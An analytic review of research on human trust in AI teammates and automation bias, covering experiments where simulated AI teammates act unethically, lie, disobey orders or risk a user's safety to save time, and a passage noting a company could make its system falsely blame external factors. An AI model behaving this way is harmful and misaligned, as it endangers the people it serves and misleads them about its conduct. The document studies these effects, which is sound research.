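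The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because reliability can be a reason that concerns the person affected. A patient with a suspicious nodule wants the right diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it. In the earlier calculation, always following the more accurate aid produced 8 errors instead of 18. A doctor who insisted on her own less accurate judgement would harm ten more patients, and she could hardly claim to have done so out of respect for them.

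Jovchevski and colleagues allow that a person may end up following the system, as long as she reflects critically and takes ownership of the decision. On this reading, her duty is to consider the case, including whether the system's record applies to it. A doctor exercises judgement if she defers after checking that the software has performed well on similar scans, but not if she defers only because "it's usually right", even though she may discharge the patient in either case.

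This reading is easier to defend, but it makes a breach difficult to detect. A person's sense of ownership is a poor guide, since many of Krügel and colleagues' participants believed the advice hadn't affected them. An organisation reviewing accepted recommendations could ask for the reasons behind them, but a rehearsed answer might still pass.

The duty is also stronger for moral questions than for questions whose answers can be checked. Doctors can eventually find out whether a nodule is malignant, so a program can build up a record that justifies deferring to it. But there is no agreed answer to whether a recruiter may favour a friend, so a person who defers to an adviser on that question can't appeal to its measured accuracy and has less excuse for deferring.

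Other people may not assign fault in the ways philosophers do. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), a laboratory experiment, suggested that decision-makers could escape punishment more easily by delegating a harmful task to a machine. Decision-makers may not feel any less responsible, though. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people divide money in a game, and found no difference in guilt or perceived responsibility between those who made the decision jointly with a machine and those who made it jointly with a human. A manager could therefore have a reason to let software choose which staff to dismiss, even if she would feel just as guilty.

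## Trust after an automated teammate acts unethically

People who have followed a harmful recommendation often have to keep working with the system that made it. A soldier whose robot scout has endangered civilians may trust it less but have no other scout to send. Researchers at Clemson University have studied this situation, mostly by asking people how much they trust an AI teammate after it acts unethically. The answers don't show whether those people would still follow its advice. Few others have studied the problem. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* counts five studies of human–AI teams that dealt with ethics, compared with 24 that dealt with performance.

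### Less trusted, but trusted to do the work

Textor and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, first studied an AI teammate that only gave advice. Participants responded to scenarios in which its recommendations either followed or broke a set of ethical principles. Breaking the principles affected both how ethical the AI seemed and how much participants trusted it. How unethical it seemed depended on the kind of principle broken, but the effect on trust did not.

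Trust did not fall measurably more after the violations that people condemned most, as it should have if it simply followed moral judgement. Perhaps people become equally cautious after any breach. Trust ratings also reflect how useful the teammate is, so a real difference between violations could have been too small to detect.

In their other study, participants worked on a team task with a simulated AI that committed ethical violations and then either apologised for them or denied them. In focus groups afterwards, participants thought worse of the AI and trusted it less, and neither the apology nor the denial repaired the damage. They still felt that they could trust it to perform tasks, so they seem to have judged its ability separately from its integrity.

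That separation is sensible up to a point. A search robot that drives past an injured civilian to save time may still draw an accurate map, and its team loses nothing by using it. But the route it recommends may reflect the same disregard for civilians. To trust such a robot "with the work", people need to know which parts involve other people's interests, and they often can't tell that from a recommendation on a screen.

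People in a focus group also hear one another's answers, and few would want to sound unconcerned about misconduct. This could have inflated their disapproval, but it is less likely to explain why they kept trusting the AI to do its job.

### Forty teams and three missions

In *Towards Ethical AI* (2024, first published online in 2022), Schelble, Lopez and colleagues tested apologies and denials in an experiment with forty teams, each with two participants and an autonomous teammate. Each team completed three missions in a simulated environment. In every mission, the teammate did something ethical or unethical and followed it with an apology or a denial.

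Teams with an unethical teammate trusted it significantly less, and they also trusted the team as a whole less. They rated the teammate as much less ethical. But their scores were no worse, and they finished their missions sooner, perhaps because some of the unethical acts were shortcuts.

The team with the unethical teammate scored as well as the others, so the teammate still helped it reach its goal. Participants trusted that teammate less anyway, so they apparently wanted more from a teammate than a good score.

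Schelble and colleagues conclude that neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust. Their experiment provides stronger evidence that trust stayed low than that the replies were useless. Every unethical act came with an apology or a denial, so the experiment could not measure how far trust would have fallen without either. An apology could have helped a little and still left trust well below that of the teams with an ethical teammate.

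The experiment could also have missed a difference between the two replies. If the researchers divided the teams evenly among the four combinations of conduct and reply, only ten unethical teammates apologised and ten issued denials. With groups of that size, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The AI also repeated its misconduct in the next mission. An apology usually implies that the offender will try not to do it again, so by the end participants had good reason to disregard the AI's apologies. The experiment therefore can't show whether an apology works after a single lapse.

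Other kinds of trust repair also fall short after repeated failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites work by Esterwood and Robert, who tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises. None of the four fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after it had violated trust three times.

### How trust could recover without better behaviour

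In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) reported results that seem to contradict this. They again used teams of two people and one AI. A confederate of the researchers secretly played the AI, which did something ethical or unethical in each of three missions. Unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust, including confidence in the AI, fear of it and monitoring of it. But by the third mission, trust in the AI had recovered to its level in the first.

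The first-mission level is a poor baseline because the researchers measured trust after each mission, and the first mission already contained a violation. Suppose people would have rated an AI 6 out of 7 before it did anything wrong, then rated it 4 after the first mission, 3 after the second and 4 after the third. Trust would have returned to its first-mission level but would still be two points below its level before the violations.

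A low starting point makes full "recovery" easier, but it can't by itself explain why trust rose between the second mission and the third. Habituation could explain the rise, since the second violation may have shocked people who thought the first was a one-off, and by the third they may have come to expect it.

Renewed reliance could have the same effect. Participants could not finish without their teammate, and each completed mission was further evidence that it could do the job. People who depend on a system may also talk themselves into trusting it, because relying on something they think badly of is uncomfortable.

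The AI can't have won back trust by behaving well, because it acted unethically in the third mission too. Fading memory is an unlikely explanation, because that violation was recent when participants gave their last ratings.

The study by Schelble and colleagues can't separate habituation from renewed reliance. Doing so would require a record of how often participants used the AI's help, or a group that could finish the missions without it. Schelble and colleagues found no significant relationship between trust and individual performance, so their results don't support the idea that successful work rebuilt trust. This doesn't rule out renewed reliance, because people can rely on a teammate more without performing better.

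The missions themselves may have caused some of the changes in trust. Trust in the human teammate also changed over time, although the AI's conduct was mostly unrelated to it. If the second mission was harder or more frustrating, people might have trusted everyone a little less after it. If ratings in the teams with an ethical AI fell and rose in a similar way, that would mean the recovery had little to do with ethics.

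*From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes research in which trust in an unethical AI stayed low even as people gained experience with it, while trust in the human partner held steady or increased. A recovery to the first-mission level is consistent with this finding if that level was already low.

### Pilots as parents

Fighter and transport crews may judge an AI teammate partly by how fully developed they think it is. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as parents of an AI that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after it acted unethically. They would probably lose that trust if it acted the same way once they felt it had matured.

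This leniency is arguably reasonable. A fault in a system still in training is weak evidence about how the system will behave later, because someone may correct the fault, whereas a fault in a finished system is more likely to remain.

But unlike a parent, who can correct a child directly, a pilot usually depends on developers to correct software and may not know whether they have. A pilot who attributes an early violation to immaturity could fly for months with a fault that nobody is fixing. The pilots' sense of responsibility might reduce that risk if it led them to report the violation and not just forgive it.

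Participants in the Clemson missions showed little of this patience. They lost trust in the unethical AI even though they had only just begun working with it. They may have had less reason to see themselves as its parents, since they hadn't helped train it and wouldn't be working with it for years.

When a mature teammate lost their trust, the pilots would want to understand how it had processed the situation and would expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to. But they worried that they wouldn't be able to follow a machine's reasoning. Lopez and colleagues point out that pilots don't expect a childlike teammate to bear moral responsibility, yet may not be able to understand an advanced one.

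Fourteen interviews about future teammates can't show how common these attitudes are, or whether pilots would be so forgiving after a real violation. But they suggest an experiment in which researchers describe the same AI to some participants as a trainee and to others as a finished product, then have it commit the same violation.

### Why an apology sometimes works

Apologies have restored trust in machines in some experiments and failed in others. One explanation comes from Pak, a Clemson psychologist who also worked on the forty-team experiment, and Rovira. In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), they treat trust repair as an attempt at persuasion. They use the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of attitude change that the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo published in 1986.

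According to the elaboration likelihood model, a message can persuade people by a central or a peripheral route. People take the central route when the message contains real information about what went wrong and they have the ability, motivation and time to think it through. A detailed explanation suits this route. A simple "I'm sorry" contains little information and suits the peripheral route, where people accept the message at face value.

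Whether someone takes the central route depends as much on the person as on the message. Pak and Rovira imagine a self-driving car that swerves and apologises without saying why. A passenger who sees the pothole and works out the reason for herself has still taken the central route.

Trust that returns by the central route should last longer and better survive later violations. It should also grow stronger if the system repeats the explanation, since people then have more chances to understand it. Trust that returns by the peripheral route should fade quickly, and an apology should become less effective when repeated. Busy people are more likely to take the peripheral route because they have little attention to spare for an explanation.

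If the effect of an apology fades, its apparent success would depend on when researchers measure trust. In an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, a robot's delayed apologies and promises restored trust, while immediate ones didn't. The researchers measured trust at the end, so the effect of the immediate apologies had more time to fade.

Pak and Rovira classify 22 attempts at repair from five experiments in this way. Counting the successes in their classification gives this result:

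| What the system offered | Successes when researchers measured trust soon afterwards | Successes when they measured it later |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Apology | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Promise | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Denial | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other replies with little information | 0 of 4 | not tested |

When explanations are excluded, three of 12 attempts succeeded when researchers measured trust soon afterwards, and none of six succeeded when they waited. This matches the direction the model predicts, but if timing made no difference, all three successes would still fall among the early measurements about 27% of the time. The evidence that explanations work better than the other attempts is a little firmer, although attempts from the same experiment are not independent.

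The model is also rather easy to adjust to fit the results. In Kohn and colleagues' experiment with self-driving cars, a simple apology worked but an explanation didn't. Pak and Rovira class that explanation as high in information, yet suggest it may have failed because it lacked substantive detail. If an explanation counts as informative only when it succeeds, no result could contradict the model.

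They call their readings of individual studies highly speculative and recommend better tests, which could measure trust immediately after a repair and again later, and vary how busy participants are. An experiment by Xu and Howard offers weak evidence of an effect of workload. Participants did some of the driving themselves, and an emotional apology seemed to help more than an explanation, but the differences weren't significant.

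### Repairing trust after misconduct

Of the five experiments that Pak and Rovira classify, only the one with forty teams examined ethical misconduct. They suggest that the AI's apologies and denials in that experiment had a weak effect that had worn off by the end of the study. The AI's repeated misconduct explains the result at least as well. Measuring trust right after the first apology would help distinguish the two explanations, because an effect that later fades should still be visible then.

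Explaining misconduct can also reduce trust. An explanation of an engine fault may show that the fault is minor, but an honest explanation of a lie confirms that the system lied. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) gave people scenarios in which an AI teammate explained its actions. Explanations increased trust when the AI had disobeyed orders and reduced trust when it had lied. People who hear why an AI disobeyed may decide that it was right to do so, but a lie is much harder to justify.

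*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot's explanation repaired trust best when it cited external factors and worst when it cited a lack of integrity. A company wanting to keep customers would therefore have a reason to make its system cite external factors even when they were not the cause.

Pak and Rovira want trust repair to make trust accurate, not as high as possible. Those aims conflict in the forty-team experiment, because an explanation that permanently restored trust in a teammate that kept acting unethically would have made participants' judgement worse. The explanations in the camouflaged-soldier experiments carried the same risk.

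*From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports a study in which a very humanlike AI that admitted its mistakes seemed less competent than a less humanlike version. An apology meant to show good principles might therefore lower an automated teammate's perceived ability, which was the part of its reputation that had survived in the focus groups.

### Reported trust and continued reliance

The Clemson studies measured how people said they felt, or expected to feel, about an AI teammate. They do not show whether people then stopped following it. Performance scores don't show this either, because a team can keep up its score by relying on the AI as before or by working around it. The 2023 experiment also measured monitoring, which is closer to behaviour, but a person can watch a teammate more closely and still do what it recommends.

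In four studies, Shank, Dew and Sajjad (2025), *Moral behaviour alters impressions of humans and AIs on teams*, asked people to judge human and AI teammates in chess, esports and poetry writing. Unethical AIs seemed more powerful, and ethical humans seemed nicer. The studies measured impressions rather than trust, but someone who thinks a chess program is unscrupulous and very strong might well still play the move it suggests.

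Trust in an automated teammate generally depends heavily on its ability. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* summarises Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis of 69 studies, which found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust in it. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes an experiment in which signs of an agent's ability and benevolence predicted whether people complied with its requests, while signs of its integrity were less predictive. Misconduct might therefore have little effect on compliance if it damages only the agent's perceived integrity, but more if it makes the agent seem indifferent to people's welfare.

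After ordinary failures, reliance falls and is slow to return. The same review reports that people who received AI advice trusted it less as soon as its accuracy dropped, and that they still relied on it less than at the start once its accuracy recovered. Misconduct may not affect reliance in the same way, because an AI can act unethically without its advice becoming less accurate.

People can also report similar trust in a system but differ in whether they keep using it. In an online experiment described by TU Dortmund, 261 people interacted with a conversational AI that had a simulated failure. Humanlike responses such as apologies restored reported trust about as well as explanations of the system's output did, but people who received explanations were significantly more likely to continue using the system.

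The gap matters for automation bias because distrust doesn't necessarily make people check an aid's recommendations, as the radiologists who mistrusted their mammography program showed. A person could condemn an AI teammate's conduct and still accept its recommendations because checking them takes time. She would report low trust after the unethical act but make the same commission errors as before.

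To test whether people still defer to an automated teammate after it acts unethically, researchers could give participants further recommendations, some of them wrong, with the contrary evidence on another screen. They would also need to include correct recommendations, because people who reject everything from an unethical teammate lose its good advice too.

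## Error or choice: how people interpret a harmful decision

When a guide leads people into danger, they may blame faulty equipment or the guide's decision to put something else ahead of their safety. Better equipment would solve the first problem, but a guide that deliberately accepted the risk may well do so again.

Kox and colleagues compared the two explanations in a single experiment. Their results are probably the closest thing to a test of whether people who defer to a system also give it the benefit of the doubt after it causes harm. However, Kox and colleagues did not set out to study automation bias and don't discuss it.

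### One explosion, two explanations

Forty-four students, nearly all Dutch, played a scout on two simulated military patrols, one in a forest and one in a deserted village. Half followed a human soldier and half followed a four-legged robot. An experimenter in the next room controlled both characters. Students with the human guide met the experimenter beforehand, while the others believed the robot was acting by itself.

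The students' task was to search for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible in an area with hidden explosives. The researchers told them that the guide could detect explosives and would choose its route accordingly. The guide's first instruction took the student safely past one. Shortly after the second instruction, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, which startled the student but did no damage. The guide then gave one of two explanations over the headset:

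- **Error:** it had failed to advise the student correctly, because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive.
- **Choice:** it had advised the quickest route because they had to keep moving and were losing time.

In both versions, the guide acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. Each student heard one explanation on each patrol, and the researchers varied the order. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 after the safe first instruction, just after the explosion, and after the explanation.

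| Judgement of the guide | Explanation given | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered all three ratings, but the ability rating fell about twice as much as the other two. Before they heard a reason, students seem to have treated the danger mainly as a failure of competence.

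After the guide blamed its sensor, ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After it described a choice, the integrity rating hardly changed and the benevolence rating fell by another half a point. Ability ratings rose after both explanations but stayed at least a point below their starting level.

Whether the guide was a human or a robot made almost no difference. For both, benevolence scores ended at 3.8 after the error and 2.7 after the choice.

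### What the ratings can and can't show

The fall in benevolence ratings could partly reflect students' understanding of what the guide had done rather than disapproval of it. Students rated whether the guide would act in their best interest, would do its best to help them and was interested in their well-being. They could hardly rate it highly on the first item after it had admitted to risking a student's safety to save time, even if they thought it had made the right decision for the mission.

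The students' other answers suggest they did disapprove of the choice. They liked the guide considerably less after the choice (about 2.8 out of 5) than after the error (about 3.5), and likeability doesn't follow from the wording of the explanation in the same way. But Kox and colleagues did not ask the students to rate whether the choice was justified. They asked an open question about the morality of the guide's decisions, but the answers they quote are about its sensors.

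The error message also began with an admission of failure, while the choice message gave a reason without conceding that the decision had been wrong. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission may have turned the error message into an apology. If so, the admission explains some of the difference in how the two messages affected trust. A guide that said "I chose the quickest route, and I was wrong to" might have regained more trust.

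Timing may also have mattered. The briefing had implied that the guide would steer students around explosives, but halfway through the patrol they learned that their safety was not its top priority. They may have rated the guide lower because it had not told them this earlier. Kox and colleagues expect that people who know a guide's priorities in advance would react differently, perhaps even to the explosion itself.

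Every student heard an explanation, so the experiment didn't measure how the ratings would have changed without one. This matters most for the ability ratings, which rose by about half a point whichever reason the guide gave. They may have risen because students calmed down after walking on safely for a while. Calming down can't explain the benevolence ratings, which moved in opposite directions depending on the reason.

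Students also rated their second guide lower than their first, in either order of explanations. The researchers had emphasised between patrols that the second guide was a different one, so distrust of the first may have carried over to the second. Nearly equal numbers of students heard the explanations in each order, so this drop is unlikely to explain the difference in ratings between the error and choice explanations.

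### How automation bias might affect the interpretation

People often accept a decision aid's recommendations without checking them, and they might treat its account of a harmful decision in the same way. The argument would run as follows:

1. People use a system's messages as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.
2. An explanation after harm is another such message, and it arrives just when people want to know what happened.
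3. People therefore accept the explanation without checking it.
4. They credit the harmful choice with good reasons and go on trusting the system.

The experiments on wrong recommendations support the first step well. The second step is plausible because reading one sentence about a weak sensor is much easier than reconstructing an accident from maps and equipment records.

The argument is weakest between the last two steps, because a person can believe an explanation without approving of the reason it gives. A student who fully believes the choice explanation has learned that her guide will risk her safety to save time, which is a reason to trust it less. Uncritical belief could therefore speed up the loss of trust. For her trust to survive, she would also have to accept the guide's judgement that the time saved was worth the risk.

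That would be deference on a moral question. It could happen, since participants who received an AI's advice about favouring a friend shifted towards it. But they were deciding about other people's interests, while the students on patrol were judging a risk to themselves. People may be less willing to defer to a machine about how much danger they should accept.

#### Did the students believe the guide?

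The students seem to have believed the explanation they heard. They had no other information in the simulation about whether the sensor was weak or the patrol was behind schedule, yet benevolence scores differed by 1.1 points between the two explanations.

This fits the third step, but it isn't evidence of automation bias. The students couldn't check the explanation, so they didn't neglect anything by accepting it. They also believed the human guide as readily as the robot, even though the human had a motive to blame the equipment after leading someone towards a bomb.

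#### Did they think better of the choice?

On the most natural reading, the hypothesis predicts that the students' view of the guide's benevolence should hold steady or recover once the guide has given its reason. It fell, even though the justification sounded official and matched part of the students' own briefing, which told them to be quick.

However, the guide gave the students a thin reason for its choice, mentioning only time. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the same experiment, describes the choice as putting timeliness and the safety of the rest of the team above the safety of one person. Some of the students might have deferred to a guide that said the delay would have exposed six colleagues to enemy fire.

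Another experiment in the dissertation shows that regular updates from a machine about its actions can protect trust. When a robot suddenly departed from the agreed plan, trust stayed stable among participants who had received such updates and fell among those who hadn't. But the updates explained a change of plan, which is easier to accept than a decision to risk the listener's safety.

The ability ratings are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Students rated the guide's ability higher after learning that its sensor couldn't detect explosives than before (3.0 against 2.4). This weakness made the guide dangerous to follow, and the guide was still using the same sensor to choose the route when students gave their last rating. Kox and colleagues had expected the admission of this weakness to hold the rating down.

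They offer two explanations. The guide may have seemed self-aware and able to learn because it recognised its part in the danger. Some students also appear to have separated the guide from its equipment. One wrote that the human guide "trusted his device", and another wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect".

The second explanation makes sense for a soldier carrying a detector, who could be given a better detector. It makes less sense for a robot, whose sensors are part of it, and in either case it does little to reassure the person following. The questionnaire asked whether the guide was competent and effective *in providing advice*, and advice based on a weak sensor is poor whether a soldier or a robot gives it, so the students may have been too generous. But the rating rose by about as much after the choice explanation, and because every group received an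 explanation, it isn't clear that the explanation caused the rise.

#### Should the robot have done better than the human?

The experiment found no sign that a justification works better coming from a robot than from a person, as it should if people defer to machines because they think machines know better. After the choice explanation, perceived benevolence fell by 0.6 for the robot and 0.4 for the human, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the prediction.

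With only 22 students in each group, though, the result is imprecise. The final benevolence ratings after the choice were equal, but the spread of the scores means the true difference could be about 0.6 points in either direction, a little more than the whole effect of the choice explanation on benevolence. A study of this size could miss a fairly important advantage for a robot.

Kox and colleagues also point out that both guides were on-screen characters that allowed little interaction. Students rated the human guide as more humanlike than the robot, but the ratings were only 2.7 and 2.2 on a five-point scale. If neither guide seemed much like a person, the study was a weak comparison of human and robot guides.

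Another problem is that the lack of a difference between the guides counts against only one version of the hypothesis. In another version, people accept explanations because they are easy to notice and save effort, so it shouldn't matter who gives them. The students heard both guides over the same headset, in the same words, so this version would also lead us to expect no difference. The fall in benevolence is therefore better evidence against it than the match between the guides.

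#### Did the students defer in the first place?

The hypothesis links deference before the harm to leniency after it, but the experiment measured only leniency. The researchers told students to stay as close to the guide as possible, and the students could not reply to it or take another route. The students also had no evidence that the guide's route was dangerous, so following it was not automation bias.

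Because every student followed the recommendation, nobody can compare those who would have deferred to it with those who would have checked it. Leniency might be common among people prone to automation bias and rare among others, and these averages would not show it.

The experiment also doesn't establish whether the students would have followed the guide again. Kox and colleagues asked whether they would take it on another mission, and the average answer was 2.5 out of 5 after the choice and 3.0 after the error. The difference was not statistically significant, but the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to one point. Students who liked the guide more or thought it more intelligent tended to be more willing to take it again, so a student could have found it callous and still wanted it on the next mission.

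### Other reasons to judge machines differently

Kox and colleagues had reason to expect a difference between the human and the robot, based on earlier research. That research offers several explanations that don't involve automation bias, and some of them could account for the same leniency.

#### Expecting machines to be faultless

People may lose more trust in a machine than in a person after a mistake because they expect machines to be almost perfect. Psychologists call this expectation the perfect automation schema. Someone who holds it would forgive a person's mistake because everyone makes them, but would conclude from a machine's mistake that it is less reliable than they had assumed.

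The ability ratings lean slightly in this direction. The explosion lowered the robot's ability rating by an average of about 1.9 points over both patrols and the human's by about 1.7, and the robot's rating had started a little higher. But chance could easily produce a gap that small.

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found the opposite with a robot that was physically in the room. Participants built block structures following instructions from a robot or a human confederate. In the second round, the instructions deliberately led to the wrong structure. The robot or confederate then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

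Trust fell more sharply after the human's mistake than after the robot's, and then returned to its starting level only for the robot. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people expect machines to be faultless, and it might look like the leniency that the automation bias hypothesis predicts.

A simpler explanation is that participants trusted the robot less to begin with, so it had less trust to lose and less to win back. The gap between their stated willingness to rely on a human teammate and on a robot teammate was also wider at the end than just after the mistake. People who defer to a machine should be more willing to rely on it, but these participants remained more willing to rely on the human. The mistake was also an error of competence, so the result is weak evidence of how people would interpret a harmful choice.

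#### Judging machines by outcomes

Hidalgo and colleagues ran experiments on moral dilemmas for their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). According to Kox's summary, they concluded that people judge a machine's action mainly by the harm it seems to cause, but also consider intention when judging a person's action, so a well-meaning person gets some credit even when things go badly.

This does not seem to have applied on patrol, where the robot's explanation mattered a great deal even though the explosion was equally harmless in both versions. The robot's final benevolence rating was 1.1 points higher after the error than after the choice, with a rough 95% range of 0.5 to 1.7. The human's ratings were also 1.1 points apart. Kox and colleagues conclude that students judged both guides by their intentions.

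That conclusion is sound for the benevolence rating, but the experiment didn't fully test Hidalgo's claim. The outcome never varied, so students' ratings could not depend on it. If a robot's choice led to someone losing a leg, people might judge it just as harshly whatever reason it gave. The questions also asked about the guide's character, whereas people judging a single action may give more weight to its result.

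A robot's priorities come from its designers, so a student who rated the robot lower may have been judging a programmer who decided to put speed first. The questionnaire didn't measure judgments of the robot and the programmer separately.

#### Expecting machines to save the greater number

Malle and colleagues (2015) used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track with fewer people. Kox and colleagues report that people blamed a human for pulling the lever and blamed a robot for not pulling it. People seem to expect a robot to save as many lives as possible, even if someone else dies as a result.

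This expectation could easily be mistaken for automation bias. People might forgive a rescue robot more readily than a human rescuer for leaving one injured person behind to reach five others. They may have considered the facts carefully and concluded that rescue robots are meant to make this choice. Their leniency would then come from a moral standard they apply to machines, and they need not have deferred to the robot's judgement.

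The students on patrol did not forgive the robot more readily than the human, but their situation differed from the trolley problem in two ways. The guide had saved time, and nothing it said suggested that saving time would save lives. The students were also at risk themselves, unlike people judging a trolley case, and someone who approves of robots sacrificing one person to save several could still resent being the person sacrificed.

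#### Treating machines like people

A simpler explanation for the match between the guides is that people apply ordinary social rules to machines. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors", and Kox draws a parallel with it. People trust those who seem to care about them, so a human or machine guide that puts them at risk to save time loses their trust.

This account predicts both main results, the fall in perceived benevolence after the choice and the lack of a difference between human and robot, without assuming any special deference to machines. It fits Guo's participants less well, because they trusted the robot less from the start and reacted less strongly to its mistake. People may apply social rules to machines only loosely, or apply them more strongly to a guide in a war zone than to a partner in a block-building game.

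The students' response may also not generalize to soldiers. Kox and colleagues note that soldiers may learn to put the mission ahead of their own safety, and so could find the guide's choice easier to accept. In one of the dissertation's experiments, a machine's expression of regret helped to restore trust among civilians but not among members of the Dutch military.

### Evidence on blame

No published experiment appears to have measured people's automation bias and then tested whether it changed how they interpreted a harmful decision, but two smaller studies address parts of this question.

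In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton had 31 people play a simplified air-traffic control game with an artificial teammate. They examined how the teammate's rank, human likeness and other factors affected trust and the sharing of blame when a task failed. According to the title, people trusted low-ranking, humanlike teammates more and blamed them less.

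The result suggests that people blame a high-ranking teammate more than a junior one, the opposite of what would happen if deference to authority led them to excuse harm. But people can fairly expect less of a junior teammate, which usually has less control over a decision, so blaming it less may be an accurate judgement of its role. Testing whether authority itself makes people more lenient would require comparing teammates with equal control but different reputations.

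Robbins-Roth, Carmody and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming*, asked participants to write about their experience after an agent had violated their trust. The themes in their responses included blame, emotional reactions, loss of trust and whether they had expected the violation, and these were strongly correlated. Blaming an agent more may cause people to lose more trust in it. But participants wrote their reflections at the end, so losing trust may instead have led them to blame the agent more.

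### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would let people check the guide's instructions and refuse them. Participants could follow an AI or human guide on a simulated patrol, with a map of known hazards on a second screen. On several legs, the guide would choose a route that the map marked as dangerous. Researchers could record how often participants took the dangerous route anyway and whether they had opened the map.

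Counting how often people deferred would not be enough, because trusting people might both defer more and forgive more. The researchers would also need to change how much people deferred. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that they would have to justify the accuracy of their route decisions, a requirement that reduced both omission and commission errors among Skitka's students. Before the harm occurred, they should announce that the requirement had ended. Otherwise, it might directly make people more critical of the explanation, regardless of how much they had deferred earlier.

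The explosion should happen on a leg where the map showed no sign of danger, so that careful participants would run into it as often as careless ones. The guide would then attribute the harm to a sensor error, attribute it to its own choice, or give no explanation. A mission log, one click away, would support the explanation for half of the participants and contradict it for the rest, for example by showing that the patrol had been well ahead of schedule. Responses from participants who received no explanation would show what people conclude from the log alone.

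Researchers should ask participants separately whether the explanation was true, whether the decision was justified and whether the guide cared about their safety. They should then give participants another doubtful instruction to see whether they still follow it. Researchers could use the same experiment to test the rival accounts by varying how severe the harm was and whether the choice saved lives or only time.

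| Account | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Automation bias shapes interpretation | People led to defer more open the log less often, believe more false explanations and find the choice more justified |
| People expect machines to be faultless | The AI loses more trust than the human after an error, however much people had deferred |
| People judge machines by outcomes | Ratings of the AI depend on the severity of the harm and hardly at all on its explanation |
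| People expect machines to save the greater number | The AI's choice seems justified when it saves lives but not when it saves time, even to people who read the log |
| People treat machines like people | The AI and the human receive similar ratings throughout |

The experiment would have to be much larger than the patrol study. If ratings varied as much as they did there, it would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in rated benevolence between an AI and a human guide. Testing whether the AI's advantage was half a point larger among people led to defer would take about 140 people in each of four groups.

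The answers about truth and justification could also differ. People led to defer might be more likely than others to believe a false story about a lack of time, and trust the guide less because of it. Automation bias would then affect how they interpreted the harm, lowering their trust in a system that described its own choice as callous and preserving it in one that blamed a sensor.
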